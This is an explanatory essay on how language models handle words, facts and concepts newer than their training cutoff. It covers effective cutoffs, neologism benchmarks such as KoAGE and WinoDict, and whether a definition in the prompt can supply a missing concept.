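# How reliably AI models judge situations that involve concepts missing from their training data

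## Missing words, missing facts and missing concepts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, and its developers stop adding documents some time before they release it. People then use the model for months or years, and many ask about events or words that are newer than the collection. They might ask whether a new financial product is safe or whether a surprising news report is true. How far anyone should trust the answers depends on what the model lacks, which may be a word, a fact or a concept. These gaps are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

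### Stored knowledge and context

Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The training program feeds in some text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the fragment that follows, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment a little more probable. It repeats this many times. After many sentences about France, the weights make "Paris" a very likely continuation of "The capital of France is". Nobody types that fact into a database, and the model has no dated entry to look up.

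A model's stored knowledge, which researchers call "parametric knowledge", is whatever it can produce from its weights alone. According to the Transparency Hub of Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, developers first pretrain a model on large and varied datasets drawn from the public internet, private collections and text generated by other models, then train it further to be a useful assistant. Anthropic also tests stored knowledge directly. It asks a model factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined.

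The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and says that Claude models may lack information about later events.

Context is the text a model receives when someone uses it: the question, any attached documents or search results, and the instructions a developer places before every conversation (the "system prompt"). Context can include this morning's news, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it. Stored knowledge is like what a student remembers during an exam, and context is like the papers on the desk.

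If a chatbot correctly names last week's election winner, its answer is weak evidence of what it learned in training, because the name may have come from a search result. Even a model without search can get recent facts from its system prompt, which can leak information from after the cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out.

### Why knowledge thins out before the stated date

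Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model's knowledge does not cover everything up to its cutoff and nothing after. They introduced the term "effective cutoff", which they defined separately for each resource. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the Wikipedia version that the model fits best.

To find that date they collected about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N fragments it is

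exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(fragment i | the fragments before it) ),

so a model that gives high probability to what actually comes next scores low. They averaged the scores for each month, after dropping the most extreme ones, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

RedPajamas, a family of openly documented models, had a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest for the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and a snapshot taken in 2023 contains many pages that have not changed for years, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Second, the tools developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ in trivial ways, such as spacing or citation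 numbers. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajamas predated 2023.

A comparison within the same study supports this explanation. The Pythia models were trained on a dataset whose makers deliberately included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the models' effective cutoff is that same month. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies has an earlier effective cutoff. What a model knows best seems to depend on how often the training text repeats it, and many outdated copies can outweigh one current copy. Another cause, unrelated to duplicates, is probably that people keep writing about an event for years, so little text has accumulated about the last months before any cutoff.

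Loosely, a model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it knows a subject well. Developers have started to acknowledge that this can be earlier than the training data cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" beside the training data cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and the training data cutoff is July 2025. By April 2026 the same page listed one model with January 2026 for both, so the two dates don't always differ.

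Two groups have measured the drop by asking models questions instead of computing perplexity. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the answers got abruptly worse. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. It then fitted each model's monthly scores with a curve that stays high, declines in a straight line and then stays low.

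| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drop | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | partial in February 2023, steep in December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 (reliable to February 2025) | low stretch begins February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
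| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | low stretch begins June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | low stretch begins June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Some of these dates are less certain than they look. When Li and colleagues resampled their questions, the date for Haiku 4.5 ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. A model's score on the news test can also drop because it was trained to decline questions about recent events, rather than because it doesn't know the answers. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused 47% of the questions from its middle period.

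The two OpenAI models at the bottom of the table have knowledge that extends past their stated cutoffs. OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date for some of Astra's training data, which may explain Astra's result. But the table shows where the decline in knowledge ends. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge stayed high only through November 2025, about three months before its stated cutoff, so even Sol fits the usual pattern if we consider only strong knowledge. Its knowledge then declines over about seven months, and the stated cutoff falls partway through that period.

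The cutoff date also varies by subject. Google gives March 2026 as the general cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash but January 2025 for some domains. Knowledge of new words also declines before the cutoff. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that five models could define only 13–30% of the new Korean words from their own cutoff year.

### Three things a model can lack

A missing word is a term that never appeared in a model's training text, or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, for something the model could already describe. "Doomscrolling", the habit of spending far too long reading bad news online, is a missing word for a model whose training text ended before anybody used the term. That text still contains plenty about news, phones and bad habits, so one plain sentence is enough to tell the model what the word refers to.

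Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, collected 2,505 recent English terms and sorted them by how they arose. Some are blends, like "doomscrolling". Some name new concepts, such as "long covid". Others are old words with a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol cars that take up charging spots meant for electric ones. A model that lacks this last sense can't tell from the spelling that the word is being used in a new way. The classification describes words, but what is missing depends on the model. Although "long covid" names something new, a model trained on ample text about COVID-19 and about lingering illness after other infections may lack only the label.

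In January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. For a model whose training ended in 2025, this is a missing fact. The model already has the concepts of a president, a military raid and a criminal charge, and it has learned about Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama whom US forces seized in January 1990. It lacks only the information that Maduro's capture happened.

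A missing concept is a way of grouping or explaining cases that someone never learned and cannot apply unaided. An educated newspaper reader of 1990, for example, lacks the concept of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its price level with some other asset, often the US dollar. The reader understands "price" and "dollar" and has perhaps heard of countries that peg their currencies. But "cryptocurrency" also has to be explained, as units of value that people pass around by changing a public ledger that many unrelated computers maintain, and the reader may then need to be told why anyone would accept such a thing as money. A few cryptographers had already proposed forms of electronic cash by 1990, but this reader doesn't know about them. Asked whether a stablecoin is a safe place for savings, the reader will probably think of a pegged currency and ask how large the central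 bank's reserves are. A stablecoin has no central bank, so the useful questions are what the issuer holds, who may exchange coins for dollars, and on what terms.

The boundary between missing words and missing concepts is not sharp. Arguably, a patient explainer can spell out any concept in older terms, and people did learn what stablecoins are from written explanations. But having a concept means being able to use it, by grouping new cases correctly and seeing which of their features matter. A person can repeat the definition of a stablecoin perfectly and still ask about the central bank. Experiments have to settle whether a definition in the prompt enables a language model to use a concept or only to repeat its wording.

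A rough way to tell the gaps apart is to rewrite the question without the new term. If the model answers correctly once a short description in familiar words replaces the term, it lacked only the word. If the rewritten question makes sense to the model but the answer depends on a recent event, it lacks a fact. If the description keeps needing further explanation, or the model still treats the case as something it isn't, it probably lacks the concept.

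One event can involve a missing word, a missing fact and a missing concept. In March 2023 USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer redeems for one dollar, fell below 90 cents because part of the money backing it was held in a bank that had just failed. Newspapers wrote that it had "depegged". A reader from 1990 could look up "depegged" in a glossary and learn about the failed bank from a news report, but still not know what kind of trouble this was. It might be like a devaluation, in which case holders have lost their money for good, or more like a run on a sound fund, in which case they should wait rather than sell. To judge which comparison fits, the reader has to understand how the coin works. USDC was back near a dollar within days.

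### The argument for distrust

The worry about missing concepts can be stated as an argument. Suppose someone asks a model to judge a case that involves C, a concept that arose or became common around or after the model's training cutoff.

1. Training gave the model too little to have concept C.
2. The context does not supply C.
3. The model does not notice this and discount for it.
4. A sound verdict on the case needs C, and the nearest familiar concept will not do.

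So nobody should trust the verdict without an outside check.

The conclusion is about whether a verdict can be trusted, since a verdict can satisfy all four premises and still be right. For example, the reader of 1990 might call a stablecoin risky for reasons that have nothing to do with stablecoins. But such a verdict is right by luck, and the person who asked for it has no way of telling.

Each premise can be false. The first is false if the training text contained enough about C, possibly under another name. People often discuss a thing for years before it gets its new name. A model's stated cutoff doesn't establish whether the premise is true, because GPT-5.6 Sol retains some facts from after its cutoff, while gpt-oss-120b does badly on events from well before its own. The premise has to be checked for each concept and model.

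Premise 2 is false if the prompt, an attached document or a search result conveys the concept well enough for the model to work with it. The word alone isn't enough, and even a definition might not be. Because the premise concerns a single conversation, the same model can be untrustworthy for one user but not for another who pasted in a good explanation.

A model "notices" a gap, in the sense used here, if its answer takes account of the gap by declining to judge, lowering its stated confidence, or saying that it is treating the new case as an instance of an older kind. The third premise is then false, whether or not the model has any inner experience. A stock sentence about training cutoffs followed by a confident verdict would not count as noticing. One reason to take the premise seriously is that models are unreliable sources on their own limits. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4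 for its training cutoff, it gave a date a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff they attribute to OpenAI.

The last premise is false whenever an old concept is enough to judge the case, and this must happen often. If a stablecoin issuer lies about its reserves, the reader of 1990 can condemn it as fraud without a theory of cryptocurrency. I expect most questions about recent developments are at least partly like this.

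Premise 4 therefore needs the closest examination. It is also the hardest to test, because only someone who already has C can tell whether the older concept leads to the wrong verdict, and the person asking the model often doesn't have C.

A missing fact needs a separate argument, because premises 1 and 4 don't apply to a model that has every concept the case requires and lacks only a fact. For example, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The model had the concepts of lead poisoning and a legal limit, but it relied on older, laxer American thresholds, and its answer included no warning that its information might be out of date.

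The argument for such cases is that the verdict depends on a fact from after the effective cutoff, the model doesn't get that fact from the context or doesn't accept it, and the answer makes no allowance for the gap. The obvious remedy is to put the fact in the prompt, which is far easier than teaching a concept. This works only if the model accepts it, and the capture of Maduro tested whether models would.

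## How well models understand words newer than their training

Premise 1 of the argument for distrust is that training gave a model too little to have the concept a case requires. Concepts are hard to count, but researchers can count new words, find out when each first appeared, compare that date with a model's training cutoff, and ask the model what the word means. A wrong definition shows that the model has not learned the idea under that name, though it may still have the concept and lack only the label.

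### How a model reads a word it has never met

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list that the developer drew up before training. A common word is usually one token. If a word isn't on the list, the tokenizer breaks it into shorter tokens that are, down to single characters if necessary. "Doomscrolling" might become "doom", "scroll" and "ing".

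During training, the model learns a set of numbers for each piece on the list that reflects how the piece is used in text. As the model processes a sentence, it repeatedly adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding pieces, which is how it distinguishes a river bank from a savings bank. Its interpretation of an unseen word therefore comes from the word's pieces and the rest of the sentence. In "doomscroll", for example, "doom" suggests something grim, "scroll" suggests a phone, and a sentence about lying awake with the news can supply the rest of the meaning.

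Older language programs often replaced a word missing from their vocabulary with a placeholder that meant "unknown". Modern tokenizers instead represent the word as known pieces in an unusual order, so nothing in the input marks it as new.

New words tend to make text less probable to a model than ordinary words do. Zheng and colleagues took 422 passages with a gap and filled each gap with a new word, with an ordinary word that also made sense there, and with each of 5,000 common words. They ranked the versions of each passage by perplexity, from lowest (most probable) to highest. On average, the ordinary word came 45th and the new word 463rd.

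### Which new words mislead most

The parts of a new word nearly always suggest some meaning, because people seldom invent words from nothing. Of the 4,271 new Korean words that Kim and colleagues collected, about 93% combined or shortened words that Korean speakers already used. Another 280 were borrowed whole from other languages, and only 29 were invented from nothing.

How much a new word's pieces mislead a model depends on the kind of word. The pieces of a wholly new form mean little, so the model has to rely on the sentence. The pieces of a blend or compound often suggest roughly the right meaning. Abbreviations are more misleading, because shortening removes most of the original words and what remains can look like something else. The Korean abbreviation *naesegabul*, for example, happens to split into the words for "next life" and "wage advance", and models interpret it that way instead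 of recovering the longer phrase it stands for. When an old word takes on a new sense, its pieces suggest only the old meaning.

Zheng and colleagues found that models gave the lowest share of correct definitions and translations for old words with new senses, even though these words were the least improbable to the models. The models tended to give the word's most common meaning. To read "ice" as a petrol car in a charging spot, for example, a model has to give the sentence more weight than the usual meaning, frozen water. Words for new concepts, such as "long covid", were the most improbable, and the tokenizer the researchers examined cut them into the shortest pieces, yet models defined more of them correctly than of the other kinds.

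Phrases made of ordinary words can mislead models in the same way. An "angel shot" is a code customers use to tell a bartender they are in danger and need help. One model in the study defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream served in a shot glass. This is a sensible guess from the words alone, but nothing in the answer suggests that it is a guess.

The evidence for ranking kinds of new words by difficulty is weaker than these examples suggest. Models also scored poorly on the English blends, but many of those words are very rare, which may explain the low scores better than their structure does. A later study, *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese expressions, mostly internet slang, and did not find old words with new senses especially hard to define. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of the old words with new senses and 49% of the newly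 coined words. For Kimi-K2.5, the best model tested, the figures were 67% and 66%.

The results probably disagree because Zhao and colleagues did not separate expressions that predate a model's training cutoff from later ones, and some of their slang is many years old. A model that has read many examples of a new sense can learn it like any other. A familiar spelling should mislead a model most when the new sense arose after training, but there is little evidence on such cases. The two Korean studies excluded old words with new meanings because it is difficult to establish when those meanings arose.

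### What one new word does to a translation

Zheng and colleagues' NEO-BENCH, the first large English test, evaluated systems that developers have since replaced, but one of its experiments isolates the effect of a new word unusually well. The researchers collected 100 English sentences that each contained a new word, then made a second version of each by replacing the new word with an ordinary one that fitted naturally but wasn't a synonym. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL translated both versions into Chinese, and people judged the translations.

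The systems translated 34–47% of the sentences correctly when they contained the new word and 67–73% when a substitute replaced it. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so the new word must account for most of the difference. One system translated "doomscrolling" as something like "doom rolling".

Some of the poor translations, however, came from the difficulty of translating new words rather than from failure to understand them. When Chinese has no equivalent, the translator has to rebuild the sentence around a description. GPT-4 passed every other test of understanding for 64 of the 100 words, but it translated only 53% of the sentences containing those words well. For words on which it had failed two or more of the other tests, it translated 31% well.

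Automatic scoring hid much of the trouble that new words caused translation systems. Researchers often grade translations with programs that estimate quality, and these programs gave high marks to systems whose translations people had judged poor. They also misranked Bing, which came first of seven systems in the human judgments but fifth or sixth on all but one of the automatic scores.

### Korean words before and after each model's cutoff

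A low score on new words can mean that a model's training ended too early or that the words are rare and difficult. To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues dated every word in their benchmark, KoAGE, and reported each model's results separately for words from before and after its training cutoff. They drew their 4,271 words from published surveys by language scholars, from web searches, and from 12.8 million documents that included newspapers, chat messages and video comments. A language model checked the automatically found candidates against dated examples of use, and a human annotator who reviewed a sample of the words it accepted agreed with 95.5% of them.

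The tests used words that first appeared in 2020 or later and covered 21 models. Thirteen are proprietary (available only through a company's service) and eight are open-weight (anyone can download them). The first task gave the model a word alone and asked for a one-sentence definition. The second task asked for the same but added a sentence in which someone had used the word. The third showed a sentence with a gap and four words to choose from. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for words from before the model's training cutoff, then for words from after it.

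| Model | Cutoff | Defines from the word alone | Defines after one sentence | Picks the word for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 proprietary models | – | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | – | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
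| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | February 2026 | 30.0 / 1.2 | 46.7 / 26.4 | 92.5 / 86.4 |

Every model defined a smaller share of the words from after its cutoff than of earlier words. On average, proprietary models defined about a third of the earlier words and a ninth of the newer ones, or nearly a third of the newer ones when given one example sentence. Some of the separate post-cutoff figures are based on few words. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score for gaps, for example, comes from 22 questions.

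The average proprietary model could not define two-thirds of the older words, which is just as relevant to premise 1. Most of these words are rare. Words that were up to a year old at a model's cutoff had appeared in a median of six of the 12.8 million documents, and models did better on words with more mentions. Models also did better on older words, by about 3.5 percentage points for each additional year, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the number of mentions.

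The decline is gradual. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 71% of the words from 2020 in the scholarly surveys but only 41% of those from 2024, although all of them predated its cutoff by at least a year. The 13–30% range for words from a model's own cutoff year continues this decline. That range describes five models and isn't a minimum, since Solar Pro 4 defined only 1.1%.

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with different words and a different grader. Lexicographers chose 1,785 words from Korean news between 2020 and 2024 and wrote the reference definitions. Nine models wrote worse definitions for the more recent words, even though most of the models were released after most of the words appeared. A word's appearance before a model's training cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the model can define it well.

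There are several reasons to treat the KoAGE figures as approximate:

- The instructions told models to write "don't know" instead of guessing, but an honest "don't know" scored the same as an invented meaning. The 11.1% shows how seldom models knew a word. It doesn't show how often they misled anyone.
- Another language model graded the definitions, and only exact matches counted. It agreed with a human rater on 91% of definitions from the word alone, but on 72% of those written after an example sentence, so the middle column is the least certain.
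- A word may have circulated before the earliest use that the researchers found, in which case some "post-cutoff" words were in the training text after all. Stricter rules for dating made little difference, and the average for proprietary models with a documented cutoff stayed between 10% and 13%.
- Models that can reason at length before they answer ran at their lowest setting. More reasoning might help with blends and abbreviations, which a patient reader can sometimes decode.

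### Why choosing a word is weaker evidence than defining it

The gap-filling scores seem to contradict the rest of the table, because proprietary models can define only 11% of post-cutoff words but choose the right one to fill a gap 83% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that when a proprietary model had failed to define a word, it still chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

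A model can answer a multiple-choice question about a new word correctly by elimination, without knowing what the word means. The sentence shows what kind of thing belongs in the blank, the wrong options may not fit, and the parts of the right word may hint at its meaning. Because the question supplies the word, the model also doesn't have to say what the word does and doesn't cover.

In the Chinese study, Zhao and colleagues wrote four sentences for each old word with a new sense and asked models which one used the new sense. One expression literally means "fish farming" and now also means keeping several romantic prospects on hold. Three of its sentences are about people who raise fish, and the fourth is about a woman who flirts with several people at once. The fourth is the obvious choice even for someone who has never heard the slang. Leading models got 96–98% of these questions right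 but defined only 55–67% of the same words. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, chose correctly 91% of the time but could define only 19% of the words.

Gap-filling scores also depend heavily on which wrong options are offered. In KoAGE, a second model checked whether any of them fitted the gap, and the researchers replaced those that did. Lee and colleagues used new words with related meanings or similar forms as wrong options, and the best model they tested, GPT-5.4, got only 66% right. By comparison, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% on pre-cutoff words in KoAGE. In the harder test, models usually recognised the general area of meaning, and most of their errors came from confusing closely related words.

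A model needs to know more than a new word's general area to judge a situation that involves it. To decide whether a new financial product is safe, for example, it has to know how the product differs from similar ones. A test that a model can pass by knowing only the general area can't show that it knows this difference. Asking for a definition gives better evidence because the model has to commit to a meaning.

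A correct definition doesn't prove that a model can use the word. Zhao and colleagues gave models slang that replaces a phrase with similar-sounding characters and asked for the original phrase. Kimi-K2.5 failed on 28% of the items that it had defined correctly. In one case it explained that an expression was a pun on "lost one's wits", then gave the word for dementia as the original. The true gap between defining and using these words is probably smaller, because a correct phrase with an extra character counted as a failure.

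### What one example sentence can repair

Among words that proprietary models had failed to define, one example sentence enabled them to exactly define 26% of the post-cutoff words and 40% of the older ones. For previously undefined words of any age, Kim and colleagues found that 37.5% of the definitions written after an example were exact. The share rises to 70.5% when it includes definitions that the grader judged to be related to the true meaning but wrong about its scope or about exactly what the word refers to.

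One sentence usually gives a model a rough idea of what a new word means. That is often enough for a person who wants the gist of a news story, but a mistake about what the word covers can reverse a judgment about whether a rule applies.

Examples help most when a word's meaning is hardest to guess from the word itself. An example raised scores by 13 points on official and institutional terms, which tend to be strings of ordinary nouns, and by 20 to 21 points on colloquial and pop-culture words. Web search narrowed the gap further but did not close it.

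Examples helped in both of the other studies. In KoNeoBench, the average score for definitions rose from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10 when models saw the word in use, and the disadvantage of newer words shrank. Some of the points were for fluency, so 7.2 doesn't mean that 72% of the definitions were right. Zhao and colleagues selected 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. Given one example sentence, the models could define 37–50% of them, depending on the model. Given three, they could define 53–67%.

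The Chinese result may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a language model wrote the example sentences after reading the correct definitions. Such sentences may reveal more about an expression's meaning than ordinary posts do. Even so, the models failed to understand between a third and a half of the expressions after seeing three examples.

### Words the model thinks it knows

Kim and colleagues also asked models how each word had been formed, for example whether it was a compound of two whole words, a blend of fragments or an abbreviation. The models answered first from the word alone and then with its correct definition.

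For words that appeared after the training cutoff, providing the definition raised the average score of proprietary models by 10.8 percentage points, from 48.5% to 59.3%. For older words, the gain was only 3.3 points, from 53.9% to 57.2%. The researchers conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that supplying a definition helps little when a model can already define the word. Among older words, the definition added just 0.2 points for those that models had defined correctly, compared with 5.3 points for those they had failed to define.

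Redundancy doesn't explain everything, because models given the definition did about two points better on unfamiliar words than on familiar ones. The researchers also gave a few models the correct component parts of each word. For three of the strongest, this fixed only 20–31% of the older words they still got wrong after seeing the definition. But the two-point difference is small, and many of the remaining errors involve borderline cases, such as whether a word is a blend or an abbreviation, where human annotators also disagree. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that a model can keep its old reading of a word after seeing a correct definition.

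If the effect is real, it would matter most for old words with new senses, which this test did not include. A word that appears often in the training data, such as "ice", already has a familiar meaning that could interfere with the new one, while a word that never appears there, such as "depegged", does not.

### From missing words to missing concepts

These studies test premise 1 only indirectly, since the premise is about concepts and the studies test words. Many of the words are new names for older concepts. One of the Korean terms means a young person who is out of work and not looking for any, and another means a sudden awkward silence. A model trained years earlier would have had no trouble with either idea.

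Kim and colleagues sorted words by transparency, meaning how well a word's parts reveal its meaning. Proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent post-cutoff words and 1.9% of the least transparent. The models were probably working out the meanings from parts they knew, which is possible only if they already have the ideas those parts express.

Proprietary models gave exact definitions for about a quarter of the post-cutoff words they had failed to define, once they had read a single newspaper sentence using the word. One sentence is rarely enough to teach a new concept, so here too the models most likely lacked only the word.

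The remaining failures are harder to interpret. The example sentence may have been uninformative, as when someone uses slang in passing. The model may have missed a pun, or an abbreviation may have contained too few clues to its meaning. Lee and colleagues asked models to recover the original words behind 396 Korean blends and abbreviations, and none scored above 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous answers. Such a failure shows that a model can't decode the word, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could understand what the word refers to if someone described it.

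Premise 1 is thus often true when "concept C" means only the idea under its new name, and it can be true even of names that appeared years before the stated cutoff. These tests can't determine how often it is true of the idea itself. To find out, researchers have to explain the idea in the prompt and test whether the model can apply it to cases that the explanation doesn't mention.

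## Whether an explanation in the prompt supplies a missing concept

Premise 2 of the argument for distrust is that the context does not supply the concept a verdict needs. A user who explains the concept in the prompt may make this premise false, depending on how well the model can use the explanation.

### What having a concept requires

A law student, for example, can usually recite a definition of negligence (roughly, carelessness that harms someone to whom one owed care) before she can do much with it. She soon learns to recognise clear cases, such as a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, but hard cases, such as a driver who looks round for one second at a crying baby, take her longer. She also has to learn what follows from a finding of negligence, for instance that the injured person can claim damages even though nobody meant any harm.

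If having the concept required all of these abilities, very few people would have it. But people who couldn't decide the driver's case often talk about negligence, and they seem to mean the same thing by it as the lawyers do.

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) explained how people can refer to things they can't identify. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers in his community could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People who buy gold rings also depend on it, since few of them could test the metal.

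Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts. Burge imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge concluded that the mistaken belief had been about arthritis all along. He then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. There the man's remark would be true, so he would be expressing a different belief. Nothing inside him differs, so his concept must depend partly on how the people around him use the word.

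People in the patient's position usually accept that the doctor has corrected a belief about their illness, and don't defend themselves by saying that they meant something else. This counts against the objection that the patient had his own broader concept, one that covered thighs, and was wrong only about which word to use for it.

### Whether a model can defer to experts

A model that has just read a definition of a new term resembles Burge's patient in some ways. It learned nearly all its other words from people who use them competently, and the definition connects the new word to the people who introduced it. By Putnam's standard, a speaker can mean elms by "elm" without being able to pick them out, so a model's failure on hard cases wouldn't prove that it lacks the concept. Models can also learn from examples in a prompt. Given one example sentence, models could define about a quarter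 of the new Korean words they had previously failed to define, and a model trained only on historical text has learned some programming from examples.

However, deferring to experts involves more than repeating their words. Burge's patient tries to use "arthritis" as doctors do, and accepts the correction because doctors know better. A model that accepted every user's objection, right or wrong, would not be deferring to expertise. The patient also remembers the correction the next day, while the model starts its next conversation without it.

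This disagreement matters less than it seems to when deciding whether to trust a model's verdict. Deference can settle what a speaker is talking about without making the speaker a good judge of it. Putnam could order an elm table, but he couldn't have checked that the wood was elm. Someone who asks a model whether a new case falls under a new concept is asking for that kind of check. So even if a definition gives the model the concept in Burge's sense, it may not give the model enough to judge new cases, as premise 2 requires.

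A model with a search tool can look up what experts have written, much as Putnam would have consulted a botanist. This helps if an expert has written about the same case or a very similar one. Otherwise, the model has to apply the concept itself, and tests can measure how well it does.

### A worked example: the guest register

Suppose a user gives a model two sentences about an invented city law: "A 'guest' is anyone, other than the owner, who sleeps in a home on more than 20 nights in a calendar year without paying for the stay. Owners must register every guest with the city." The user then asks which of the following people the owner must register.

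| Case | In everyday English | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| A cousin sleeps on the sofa from January to June and pays nothing | guest | guest |
| A friend stays for 60 nights, pays no rent and buys the household's food | guest | unclear |
| The owner's ten-year-old daughter lives at home | not a guest | guest |
| An old friend visits for one weekend | guest | not a guest |

The cousin is a clear case. Only a wrong answer about him would be informative, because a model that skipped the definition and relied on the ordinary meaning of "guest" would also say that the owner must register him.

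The friend who buys food is a borderline case, because the two sentences don't establish whether groceries count as payment. A model that answers with a confident yes or no has added an assumption. A better answer would identify the groceries as the difficulty and ask what the law is for. If the city wants to count residents who appear on no rental contract, the friend belongs on the register. If it wants to find people who depend on someone else for housing, he perhaps doesn't, since he contributes food in return. People who work with a concept usually learn both its definition and its purpose, but a short definition often leaves the purpose out.

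The daughter fits the definition but not the everyday meaning of the word. A model that tells the owner not to register her has reverted to the everyday meaning. A model that includes her, and adds that the city may not have intended to make parents register their children, has applied the definition and flagged the odd result. The weekend visitor is the reverse case, fitting the everyday meaning but not the definition.

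The user can then replace "guest" with a made-up word, such as "morvel", and ask again. If the model now includes the daughter, the familiar word caused the earlier mistake. If it still leaves her out, it has trouble applying the definition.

To test whether the model can work out consequences, which none of these questions does, the user might ask what happens if the cousin starts paying rent in April. By then he has slept there for about 90 nights without paying, so he remains a guest for the rest of the year and stops being one in January. A model with only a rough understanding of the law would probably answer that he stops being a guest as soon as he pays.

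### Invented words in old puzzles

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) was an early controlled experiment of this kind. It started from Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators, so anyone solving the puzzle has to understand that one word.

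The researchers replaced the key word with an invented one and supplied a dictionary definition. The councilmen now refused the permit because they "plested" violence, with "to plest" defined as to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. They made 496 such puzzles from two existing collections, Winograd and WinoGrande. To get a model's answer, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate and checked which version led the model to assign a higher probability to the rest of the text. Random guessing would score 50%.

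The strongest model tested, Google's PaLM 540B, was given five solved puzzles before each new one. The table compares its accuracy with the human score.

| What the puzzle contained | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The original word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| An invented word and a synonym | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| An invented word and a definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| A familiar word with a new meaning, and a definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |
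| An invented word and no explanation | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| People given an invented word and a definition | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The definition helped a great deal, since PaLM was guessing without it. But PaLM scored about 17 points lower with the definition than with the original word, even though it certainly had the concept of fear. Replacing the definition with a synonym closed more than half of that gap. PaLM was evidently much better at swapping one word for another than at working from a description to an idea it already had. It also did worse with longer definitions than with short ones.

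Familiar words with new meanings were harder for models than invented words, by 3 points in one collection and 8 in the other. The switch from "guest" to "morvel" is designed to reveal this difference. Kim and colleagues found that a correct definition sometimes fails to change a model's analysis of a familiar Korean word, which is weak evidence for the same pattern.

PaLM is long out of date, so its exact scores don't show how well current models would do. A more lasting limitation, which Eisenschlos and colleagues acknowledged, is that nearly all the invented words stood for ordinary English ones. A model could succeed by working out which word the definition described, so the puzzles test missing words more than missing concepts.

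To partly address this, they wrote 20 more puzzles around meanings that have no single English word, such as the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear a garment for the first time. PaLM got 76% of these right, about the same share as before, so it probably hadn't been relying on a matching English word. The sample is small, though, and *estrenar* combines familiar ideas, so it needs much less explanation than a concept such as a stablecoin.

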